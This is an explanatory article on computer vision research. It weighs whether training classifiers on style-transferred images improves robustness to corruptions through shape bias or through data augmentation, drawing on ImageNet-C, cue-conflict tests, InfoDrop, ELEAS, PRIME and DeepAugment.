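# Why training on style-randomized images makes classifiers more robust to image corruptions: shape bias or data augmentation

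## Stylized images, shape bias and corruption benchmarks

Image classifiers trained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles make fewer errors on noisy, blurred or snow-covered pictures than classifiers trained only on ordinary photographs. They also rely more on the shapes of objects and less on their textures. Researchers disagree about whether the greater reliance on shape reduces the errors, or whether the greater variety of the training images causes both changes.

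*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) reported that training on stylized images increased both shape bias and robustness to corruptions, and attributed the robustness to the shape bias. *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) argued that the robustness comes from data augmentation instead. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training images while keeping their labels, so a lemur repainted in an Impressionist style is still labeled a lemur. Stylization remains in use, and *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) combined it with computer-generated training images. The dispute is about why it works, and most of the relevant experiments share a few tools.

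### Repainting a photograph

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of fur, appears at each place in the image. The average and spread of these numbers carry much of the image's style, while the positions of the high and low values carry its layout. An algorithm can therefore change the style and mostly preserve the layout by adjusting only the averages and spreads.

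Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, built a fast style-transfer method on this idea. Their central operation, adaptive instance normalization or AdaIN, takes a feature map $x$ from the photograph and the matching map $y$ from a painting:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\left(\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)+\mu(y)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a map over all its positions. For each map, the algorithm subtracts the photograph's mean, divides by the photograph's standard deviation, multiplies by the painting's standard deviation and adds the painting's mean.

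Suppose one map of the photograph holds the four values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the painting's map has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, multiplying by 10 and adding 20 gives an output of 6, 18, 22 and 34. The largest value stays in the same position, but the map's mean and standard deviation have doubled. Huang and Belongie illustrate the idea with a map that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average on that map, and the output takes on that high average while keeping the photograph's spatial arrangement.

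An encoder, made of the early layers of an already trained classifier, turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, and a decoder is trained to turn the adjusted maps back into a picture. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the effect. The decoder receives $(1-\alpha)$ times the photograph's own maps plus $\alpha$ times the AdaIN output. At $\alpha=0.5$, the four values above become 4.5, 13.5, 16.5 and 25.5.

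Geirhos and colleagues applied this algorithm to all of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes, to create Stylized-ImageNet. For each photograph, they drew one painting at random from a set of 79,434, transferred its style at full strength ($\alpha=1.0$) and kept the original label. They stylized each photograph only once, so Stylized-ImageNet is the same size as ImageNet and does not include the same photograph in several styles.

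A test with BagNets, networks whose design restricts them to small patches of the image, checked whether the repainting removes useful texture. A BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel patches had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for 10.0% of stylized pictures when trained and tested on those. In the same comparison, ResNet-50, which has no such restriction, fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. Small patches are therefore of little use for classifying stylized images, while larger-scale structure still suffices for most of them. The repainting also changes colours and adds tens of thousands of new styles to the training set, so a robustness gain from stylized training does not by itself favour either shape bias or data augmentation as the explanation.

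### Two tests of reliance on shape

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. They define a texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning statistics that do not vary from place to place, as in elephant skin. A picture packed with bottles counts as a texture although a single bottle does not, so the boundary between shape and texture depends partly on scale.

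Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict test uses images whose shape and texture come from different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday categories, and kept only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might fail to answer "elephant" only because it could not recognize that piece of elephant skin. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, which gives 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, since they contain no conflict. They made the test images with an older, slower style-transfer method than AdaIN, so that their results would not depend on a single way of stylizing.

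A network's shape bias is then the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

A network that gives the shape category for 180 of the 1,200 conflict images, the texture category for 620, and neither for the remaining 400 has a shape bias of 180 / (180 + 620), or 22.5%. The ratio excludes the 400 wrong answers. A much worse network with 45 shape answers, 155 texture answers and 1,000 wrong ones would also score 22.5%. The score therefore measures how often a network gives the shape category when it gives one of the two, not how well it recognizes shapes. This matters because Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026)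 describe the test as still the de facto standard, though they have doubts about it.

People mostly classified the images by shape, while the networks trained on ImageNet more often went by texture. Ten human observers saw each image for a fifth of a second, with instructions that favoured neither cue. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture category, 95.9% matched shape. The figure was 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the usual reference model in this literature. It was 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for the older AlexNet.

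The second test instead destroys shape and keeps texture. The experimenter cuts each image into a grid of patches, shuffles them and measures how often the network still classifies the image correctly. Shuffling should reduce accuracy much more for a network that needs the overall arrangement of contours than for one that relies mainly on local texture, so *lower* accuracy on shuffled images counts as evidence of *greater* reliance on shape.

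*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) contains an early use of this patch-shuffling test. Mummadi and colleagues follow the version in *Defective Convolutional Networks* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019), with grids of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 patches. Both groups score only images that all the networks under comparison classify correctly when intact, because otherwise an inaccurate network could be mistaken for one that relies on shape. Luo and colleagues tested a network in which they had permanently switched off many neurons in the early layers to block fine texture. Its accuracy was 96% on the 2×2 grid, 57% on 4×4 and 9% on 8×8, lower each time than that of the ordinary network it was based on. By contrast, an 18-layer network that Mummadi and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet classes still classified 67% of images correctly after 4×4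 shuffling, where guessing would give 5%.

Patch shuffling with a fine enough grid removes much of the texture as well as the shape, and in the early study all the models had similar accuracy at the finest setting. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports that shuffled images are almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others, and rejects shuffling as a way of isolating texture for that reason. The safest comparisons are between networks of the same architecture that differ only in their training. Even then, a low score directly shows only that the network gets less out of local patches. We can only infer that it uses shape instead, and the inference is stronger if the cue-conflict test also indicates a shift toward shape.

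### ImageNet-C and its two scores

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for corruption robustness. It applies 15 kinds of simulated corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions fall into four groups, and AlexNet's error rates show that they differ considerably in difficulty.

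| Group | Corruptions | AlexNet error, averaged over severities |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | 89–92% |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 79–83% |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | 57–87% |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | 61–85% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions they were not trained on. They supply four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise, for tuning.

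Because some corruptions are so much harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet is the reference network, so it scores 100 by construction. Mummadi and colleagues instead report mean corruption accuracy, or mCA, which is the percentage of correct answers averaged over all corruptions and severities, with no reference network.

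For example, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise and a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 70.7%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 70.7 / 88.6, or 79.8%. On images with altered brightness, the error rates are 56.5% for AlexNet and about 32.0% for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 32.0 / 56.5, or 56.6%. If these were the only two corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE would be the average of the two corruption errors, 68.2%. Its accuracies are 29.3% and 68.0%, so its mCA would be 48.7%.

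As a network becomes more robust, its mCE falls and its mCA rises. Over all 15 corruptions, the standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports its average accuracy (mCA) as 39.2%, against 21.1% for AlexNet. With stylized images added to the ordinary training set, ResNet-50's mCE falls to 69.3 and its mCA rises to 45.2%.

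Mean corruption error (mCE) and mCA could rank two closely matched networks differently, because mCE gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well. One extra percentage point of error adds about 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness, where AlexNet does comparatively well, but only about 1.1 points for impulse noise. mCA also depends heavily on how many classes the network has to choose between. The 18-layer network that Mummadi and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs reaches an mCA of 64.7% on 20 classes, which can't be compared with a ResNet-50's 39.2% on 1,000 classes to judge which network is more robust.

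A more serious complication is that both scores also reflect clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on undamaged images. Rusak and colleagues suggest treating clean accuracy as a rough upper limit on accuracy under corruption, since a network that misclassifies a clean image is unlikely to classify a corrupted version correctly. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images and 21.1% of corrupted ones correctly, a drop of 35.4 points. ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to 39.2%, a slightly larger drop of 36.9 points, even though its mCE is much better. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who also define a relative mCE based only on this drop, concluded that the robustness gains between these generations of networks mostly reflect better overall accuracy.

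Of the same two networks, AlexNet has the higher shape bias, 42.9% against 22.1%, and also the worse mCE. This is not enough to conclude that relying on shape does harm, because the networks also differ in architecture and by almost 20 points in clean accuracy. A fair test has to keep architecture and clean accuracy roughly fixed and change only the training. Mummadi and colleagues tried to do this with a set of 18-layer networks that all scored about 87% on clean images.

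## The case that reliance on shape is the cause

The original argument for the shape explanation was based on how corruptions affect an image, not on a comparison of matched networks. Noise, rain and snow change an image at the scale of a few pixels. Fur and brickwork are recognizable at roughly the same scale, so modest damage can make a texture unrecognizable. A dog's outline is much larger and can stay recognizable even when snowflakes hide many of its pixels. If so, a network that identifies dogs by their fur should start to fail in light snow, while one that uses the outline should keep working in heavier snow. Geirhos and colleagues think this also explains why people, who consistently go by shape, recognize objects so well in poor images.

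The argument requires that stylized training take texture away as a usable cue, and the evidence for that is good. The BagNet test points that way even with larger patches than 9×9 pixels. With 33×33-pixel patches, top-five accuracy was 86.4% on ordinary photographs but 48.9% on stylized images, and with 17×17 it fell from 80.3% to 29.3%. Features learned from photographs also transfer badly to stylized images, where an ordinary ResNet-50 has a top-five accuracy of only 16.4%. In the other direction, the network trained on stylized images reaches 82.6% on photographs. (That second figure is a little less surprising than it looks, because all of these networks started from weights already trained on photographs.)

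In the cue-conflict test, shape bias was 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 81% for the one trained on stylized images. In many of the 16 categories, the model trained on stylized images had a shape bias close to that of humans.

The best evidence for this explanation is that the robustness extends to distortions absent from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues tested the network trained only on stylized images on eight distortions of adjustable strength, including uniform noise, reduced contrast and controlled scrambling of local structure. It outperformed the ordinary network on almost all of them and approached human accuracy, despite being a few points less accurate on the undistorted images. A year earlier, Geirhos and other co-authors had found that networks trained on one distortion generally do not become robust to others. If training on altered images only teaches a network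 to handle the alterations it has seen, training on images restyled as paintings should not help with noise. Something more general must have changed, and reliance on shape is an obvious candidate.

### The ImageNet-C results by type of corruption

The detailed ImageNet-C results are less clear-cut. They cover four versions of the same ResNet-50: one trained on photographs, one on stylized images, one on both jointly, and one trained on both and then tuned for 60 more passes on photographs alone. The following figures are averages of the corruption errors that Geirhos and colleagues list for each of the 15 corruptions, where lower is better.

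| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Stylized only | 72.2 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Both jointly | 67.0 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| Both, then tuned on photographs | 76.8 | 77.9 | 67.2 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

Training jointly on style-randomized images and photographs lowers the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions and raises it by about a point or less on the other two, zoom blur and brightness. Fine-tuning on photographs afterwards reverses more than half of the improvement.

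The stylized-only network fits the shape explanation poorly. It has by far the highest shape bias of the four networks but also, narrowly, the worst mCE. It improves on ten corruptions, including snow, contrast, pixelation and all three kinds of noise. But it loses 14 points on defocus blur, 11 on zoom blur, more than 12 on JPEG compression and 22 on brightness, and these losses cancel the gains. If reliance on shape were all that mattered, this network should have been the most robust of the four.

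Defenders of the shape explanation can reasonably reply that the stylized-only network is a worse classifier overall. Its clean accuracy is 60.2%, against 76.1% for the ordinary network, and this counts against it in mCE. The effect can be large, as with brightness. The network's corruption error of 79.0 means that it misclassifies about 44.6% of the brightened images, since AlexNet misclassifies 56.5%. But it already misclassifies 39.8% of clean images, so the change in brightness raises its error by only about 5 points. The ordinary network's error rises by about 8 points, from 23.9% to 32.0%. Poor clean accuracy therefore accounts for most of the stylized-only network's error on brightness, the corruption where it appears to do worst.

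Applying the same conversion to all 15 corruptions, using AlexNet's published error rates, gives each network's mean accuracy on corrupted images. Dividing that by its accuracy on clean images gives the fraction of accuracy the network keeps when images are corrupted.

Comparing this with shape bias also requires scores for the two networks with mixed training, since the 81% is for the network trained only on stylized images. Kim and colleagues later tested the other two on cue-conflict images. The network scored 36.6% after joint training and 22.9% after further tuning on photographs, compared with 22.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

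| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | mCA | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 22.2% | 76.1% | 39.2% | 51.5% |
| Both, then tuned on photographs | 22.9% | 76.7% | 41.5% | 54.1% |
| Both jointly | 36.6% | 74.6% | 45.2% | 60.6% |
| Stylized only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.4% | 65.5% |

Measured this way, robustness rises with shape bias across all four networks, which is probably the reading of these data that most favours the shape explanation. Low clean accuracy alone does not explain the trend, since AlexNet has even lower clean accuracy and keeps only 37% of it under corruption. That comparison is loose, however, because AlexNet's architecture is so different.

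However, the share of stylized images in the last stage of training rises in nearly the same order as shape bias. Two of the networks finished on photographs alone, one on an even mixture and one on stylized images alone. If the variety of the images were the cause, we would expect much the same ranking. Comparing these four networks cannot show whether shape bias or exposure to stylized images matters, because the two rise together.

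The network tuned on photographs comes closest to separating the two explanations. Its shape bias is almost back to the ordinary level, yet its mCE is still 2.9 points better, and its clean accuracy is only half a point higher. This suggests that some of the robustness survives without the shape bias. But shape bias measures only which cue a network prefers, and a network might go back to preferring texture while still being able to use shape.

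Kim and colleagues showed networks images that carry only shape and scored how high each network ranked the correct class, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The tuned network averaged 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network and 0.73 for the jointly trained one, so it seems to have kept most of what it learned about shape. This suggests a more defensible version of the shape explanation, in which a network is protected because it can use shape when texture fails. A network could have that ability with an unremarkable shape bias. But the jump from 22% to 81% is then weak evidence for the explanation, because it is a change in the network's preference for shape, not in its ability to use shape.

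### Why blur is the exception

Geirhos and colleagues noticed the blur problem and offered two possible reasons. Paintings may give Stylized-ImageNet images more fine detail than photographs have, and the network may have come to depend on sharp edges.

Dependence on edges fits the shape explanation well. Blur is one of the few corruptions that directly degrade outlines, so a network that relies on outlines should do worse on blur and better on noise. This prediction is more specific than "shape makes networks robust", and the stylized-only network's results mostly match it. But joint training also raises shape bias, and it lowers error on three of the four kinds of blur, with motion blur going from 78.0 to 69.4.

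The suggestion about fine detail concerns the statistics of the training images, not shape, and if we accept it for blur, we can hardly rule it out for noise. A network trained on a million pictures covered in irrelevant brushstrokes may have learned to ignore irrelevant fine detail, which would help with Gaussian noise even if the network had become no better at recognizing outlines.

### Discouraging texture without repainting

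*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to push a network toward shape without changing the training photographs. The method modifies dropout in the network's early layers. Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen outputs of a layer to zero during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Informative Dropout, or InfoDrop, is more likely to zero an output if the image patch behind it looks like its surroundings. It therefore tends to zero outputs for patches of fur or sky more often than outputs for the tip of an ear, which looks different from everything nearby.

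The measure of how much a patch $p$ stands out is its self-information, which Shi and colleagues estimate by comparing it with the patches $p'$ in its neighbourhood:

$$I(p)=-\log\sum_{p'}e^{-\lVert p-p'\rVert^2/2h^2}+\text{const}$$

Each neighbour that closely matches $p$ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and each one that differs strongly adds nearly nothing, so a patch among near-copies of itself gets a low score. The constant $h$ sets how close a match has to be. The chance of zeroing the output is proportional to $e^{-I(p)/T}$, where the temperature $T$ controls how selective the method is. At $T=0.03$, one of the settings Shi and colleagues use, a patch whose score is lower by 0.07 is about ten times as likely to have its output zeroed. At a very high temperature, all patches are equally likely to have their outputs zeroed, and the method becomes ordinary dropout. After training, Shi and colleagues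 remove InfoDrop and tune the network briefly on clean images. The network they test is therefore a standard one that has to ignore texture without InfoDrop.

Reliance on shape was measured by patch shuffling. On images shuffled in a 4×4 grid, the ordinary network kept 93.0% of its accuracy on intact images, while the InfoDrop network kept 79.9%. On a 2×2 grid, the figures were 99.2% and 95.4%. The two networks have the same design, but there is no cue-conflict score to support the result.

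Shi and colleagues tested robustness to corruptions by applying 18 of them, at the mildest of five severities, to Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories. InfoDrop raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 66.4% to 69.6% and on snow from 53.1% to 56.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 83%. But InfoDrop lowered accuracy on defocus blur from 66.0% to 62.5% and on zoom blur from 62.9% to 58.6%. Shi and colleagues explain these losses much as Geirhos and colleagues did: blur distorts shapes, while most other corruptions mainly damage texture.

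This is better evidence for the shape explanation than its size suggests. The improvement averages only about 0.4 points over the 18 corruptions, because the losses on blur cancel most of the gains on noise. But the network trained only on stylized images also does better on noise and worse on blur. Here the same pattern appears without any paintings in the training set, so unusually detailed brushwork can't be the reason.

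InfoDrop might still make a network tolerate noise for reasons unrelated to shape. It leaves the photographs unchanged but zeroes outputs at random, so the later layers never receive quite the same version of a picture twice. That resembles adding noise inside the network. Ordinary dropout would be the natural control. Shi and colleagues ran it for a different task, recognizing new categories from a single example. Ordinary dropout barely helped there (35.5% accuracy against 35.2% without it), while InfoDrop at its best temperature reached 37.9%. Their corruption results compare networks only with and without InfoDrop. Running the same control on noisy images would take little effort and be quite informative.

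Shi and colleagues argue that a network can rely too much on shape. They varied the temperature to produce networks that relied on shape to different degrees, as measured by their errors on 3×3 shuffled images. They trained these networks on photographs and tested them on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy rose with reliance on shape up to a "sweet spot" between shape and texture, then fell. The sweet spot was different for each kind of picture.

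If corruptions behave in the same way, the stylized-only network may have too much shape bias, and joint training, at a shape bias of 36.6%, may be nearer the best level. This would explain the puzzle in the ImageNet-C results. But nobody can tell in advance what the best level is, so almost any result would fit. If robustness rose with shape bias, the network would be judged still below the best level, and if robustness fell, past it. The experiment also did not include noise, blur or weather, so the existence of a best level for those is a conjecture.

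More recently, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective instead, in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*. They reason that texture consists mainly of fine detail, or high spatial frequencies, and shape mainly of coarse structure. Their frequency-based method makes a blurred copy of the input to each of the network's first three convolutional layers by filtering out the high frequencies, and adds a penalty when the layer responds differently to the original and the copy. A layer can keep this penalty low only by ignoring detail that blurring removes.

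Their other method adds a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the network's internal representations of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. This is meant to encourage reliance on shape, on the assumption that cats, for example, are more alike in shape than in coat. Both methods use the ordinary training images with the usual random crops and flips, but the frequency-based one also uses blurred copies in training, which matters for interpreting its results.

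Ranabhat and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on its corrupted counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy over 19 corruptions rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with the frequency-based method and to 69.1% with the contrastive one. Setting the changes in accuracy beside those for InfoDrop, in percentage points, brings out a difference:

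| Method | Clean | Noise | Blur | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDrop, Caltech-256 | +0.2 | +3.4 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| Frequency-based, CIFAR-10 | −0.6 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Contrastive, CIFAR-10 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

The frequency-based method has the opposite effects to InfoDrop. It helps with blur, as expected of a network that has learned to treat a picture and its blurred copy alike, but it hurts on noise, mostly impulse noise (53.4% to 45.9%). If both methods make networks rely on shape, "shape" must mean something different in each case. InfoDrop favours sharp edges and corners, while the frequency-based method favours what remains after blurring. The claim that shape protects against corruption is hard to assess while "shape" has both meanings.

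The contrastive method raises clean accuracy more than accuracy under corruption, so there is no sign that it adds robustness beyond making the classifier better in general. In the same comparison, a network with push-pull layers, a modified form of convolutional layer, scored 70.3% on the corruptions. That was higher than either method, mostly because the network did far better on noise.

The more basic problem is that Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias. They assume that their methods increase it and leave the test on stylized images to future work. They also acknowledge that the contrastive loss might reward background features that correlate with a class. Their results are at best compatible with the shape explanation. A difference as small as 0.3 points might also reverse with another random initialization.

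### Edge maps over scrambled photographs

By far the largest improvement credited to shape comes from Tripathi, Singh and colleagues, in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*. They point out that stylized training discourages texture without directly rewarding the use of shape, and they designed a method, ELEAS, to do the latter. It takes two random training photographs. The first becomes an edge map $s$. The method cuts the second into a 4×4 grid and shuffles the patches, which gives a scrambled picture $t$ with plenty of texture and many misleading edges. The training image is a blend of the two,

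$$x=\lambda t+(1-\lambda)s$$

and carries the label of the edge map. The weight $\lambda$ is random, drawn from a distribution with an average of 0.8, so the outline that determines the correct answer typically makes up only a fifth of the mixture. Half of each training batch consists of these blends and half of ordinary photographs. To classify a blend, a network has to find a faint coherent outline among stronger, incoherent ones.

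The mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 fell from 75.0 to 58.5, more than twice the improvement from joint training on stylized images and photographs. Clean accuracy rose only from 76.4% to 77.1%, so better classification in general doesn't explain the drop in mCE. The mCE of larger networks improved about as much. Tripathi and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the method's ability to encode object shape, and they say their evidence supports a causal link.

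Their cue-conflict scores don't fit that claim very well. ELEAS raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.8% to 23.5%, less than 4 points. Joint training on Stylized-ImageNet raised it by more than 14 points but improved mCE by less than half as much as ELEAS did. Tripathi and colleagues also compared ELEAS with shape-texture debiased training, an earlier method that trains the network to identify the sources of both the shape and the texture in stylized images. For ResNet-101, the earlier method gave a higher shape bias than ELEAS (27.7% against 26.0%) but a worse mCE (62.2 against 53.5). The same was true for ResNet-152.

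Tripathi and colleagues reply, fairly, that the cue-conflict test favours networks trained on style-transferred images because it uses such images, and that it ignores every image for which a network names neither its shape category nor its texture category. They put more weight on the "shape factor", the fraction of a network's internal dimensions that encode shape, estimated from how the network responds to pairs of images that share a shape. ELEAS raised ResNet-50's shape factor from 0.170 to 0.195, while the earlier method raised it to 0.185. As evidence for the causal link, they report that networks with a higher shape factor tend to have a lower mCE.

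That correlation comes from comparing networks that differ in architecture as well as training, and it has clear exceptions. Tripathi and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Their largest transformer, with ordinary training, has a shape factor of 0.216 and an mCE of 33.1. The ResNet-152 trained with ELEAS has a higher shape factor, 0.228, but a much worse mCE of 53.0. ELEAS raised the smallest transformer's shape factor by only 0.007 but lowered its mCE by almost 14 points. It lowered the ResNet-50's mCE by only slightly more, although it raised that network's shape factor by 0.025. Tripathi and colleagues concede that their method doesn't guarantee what a network will learn from it.

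ELEAS certainly varies the training images. Every pass over the data uses new pairs of photographs and new mixing weights, and in most of the blends the object is faint and overlaid with clutter. A network could become robust from training on such images without any special role for shape. A more direct test would use edge maps without the random mixing. Mummadi and colleagues trained networks this way and found that it raised shape bias even more than stylized images did, so the robustness of those networks is a good test of the shape explanation.

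The same ambiguity was there from the beginning, when Geirhos and colleagues remarked that Stylized-ImageNet might be useful as data augmentation. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) classifies training on it as "an extreme form of augmentation".

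## The case that varied appearance is the cause

Mummadi and colleagues see stylization as a strong form of data augmentation. It varies the appearance of images a great deal while keeping them fairly close to the "data manifold", roughly the set of images that look like natural photographs. A network that has to give the same label across all this variety learns features that still predict the label when appearance changes, and these features "need not necessarily be shape-based". Stylization also makes texture a less reliable guide to the class, so shape bias rises, but they call that rise "only a byproduct".

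A cue that survives repainting isn't necessarily shape. Suppose a network has to tell zebras from donkeys, and can use either the fine texture of the coat or the broad stripes. The fine texture gives the right answer for 95% of photographs, but for only 50% of repainted images, which is chance, because brushwork has replaced it. The stripes are wide enough to survive and give the right answer 85% of the time in both kinds of image. A network trained only on photographs does best with the fine texture. A network trained on an equal mixture of photographs and repainted images does better with the stripes, because the fine texture is now right only (95 + 50) / 2 = 72.5% of the time. If noise then wipes out the fine texture, the first network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at about 85%. Stripes are a repeating pattern, which makes them a texture by Geirhos and colleagues' definition,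 so the second network is more robust without relying any more on shape.

Real networks combine many cues, but the BagNet test does not rule out something like this, because repainting left some local patterns usable in the larger patches.

### Robustness to unfamiliar damage

The augmentation explanation also has to account for robustness to corruptions that never appeared in training. Geirhos's earlier finding that training on one distortion generally doesn't help with others seems to count against it. The usual reply is that a single distortion has too little variety, so a network can learn to cope by adapting to that distortion in particular. If every training image changes in a different way, the network can't adapt like this and does better to ignore whatever the changes affect.

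More varied training changes are also more likely to include some that resemble an unfamiliar corruption. In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) point out that there are far too many possible corruptions to include in a training set, so they aim to cover as much of the range as possible with a limited number of altered images. Their method, also called PRIME, uses three kinds of random change: filters that strengthen or weaken coarse and fine detail, smooth displacements that warp the image, and remappings of its colours. They trained 18-layer networks on 100 ImageNet classes with different combinations of the three. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images, in percent.

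| Changes used in training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 49.7 |
| Filters | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 64.1 |
| Displacements | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 53.8 |
| Colours | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 59.9 |
| All three | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |

Each family of transformations helps with different corruptions, and all three together do best overall, as we would expect if each covers a different kind of image change. Most surprisingly, changing colours raised accuracy on noisy images by 40 points, although Modas and colleagues added no noise in training. Noise may not have been entirely unfamiliar to the classifier, however, since they also found that blending recoloured versions of an image can produce something that looks like noise.

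PRIME's final training image is a weighted average of the original and several altered versions. According to Modas and colleagues, this blending both widens the range of images and keeps each one close to the original. Mummadi and colleagues propose much the same two conditions for stylization. As Modas and colleagues increased the strength of the changes, accuracy on corrupted images rose to a peak and then declined slightly.

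Stylized-ImageNet has only one repainted copy of each photograph, but PRIME suggests that one copy can provide enough variety for this explanation to hold. Accuracy under corruption was 65% with a single fixed altered copy of each photograph, 67.2% with four copies, and 68.8% with new alterations throughout training. A network apparently doesn't need to see many versions of the same photograph, provided that different photographs are altered in different ways.

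A network may not need to learn many new features to become more robust. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters and used corrupted images to retrain only the numbers that scale and shift its feature maps. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. This method doesn't defend against unknown corruptions, because the network trained on the corruption itself. But the result indicates that ordinary training already produces fairly robust features and gives them too little weight. Augmentation could work largely by correcting those weights.

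### DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, introduced DeepAugment, a method designed for variety with no particular regard to shape. It uses two image-to-image networks, one that compresses and reconstructs images and one that increases their resolution. While a network processes a photograph, DeepAugment randomly sets weights to zero, reverses their signs or transposes them, and distorts the signals passing between layers. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that they did not choose these modifications carefully. The output usually still shows the same object, but with distortions that would be hard to design by hand. They trained a classifier on the original ImageNet photographs together with two altered copies, one from each network.

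DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 60.4, compared with 69.3 for joint training on stylized images and photographs. It did better than joint training on all 15 corruptions, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%. The corruption error for defocus blur fell from 75 to 59, whereas training only on stylized images had made it worse. The error rate on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs also fell, from 58.7% to 54.2%.

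The results from the two image-to-image networks fit the idea that variety matters. Training with altered images from only one network gave an mCE of 64.0 or 67.0, depending on the network, while using both gave 60.4. Using both also doubled the number of altered images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Adding AugMix, which combines simple operations such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colours, lowered mCE to 53.6.

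In the conclusion of *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse augmentation helps by reducing texture bias, since it often distorts textures. Gavrikov and Keuper later measured the shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment at 39%, compared with 21% for an ordinary one. That is slightly higher than joint training on stylized images produces. So DeepAugment, which isn't specifically designed to teach shape, raised both shape bias and robustness, just as stylization does. In both cases, it is unclear whether the robustness comes from the shape bias or from the varied appearance of the training images.

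### How close the altered images need to be

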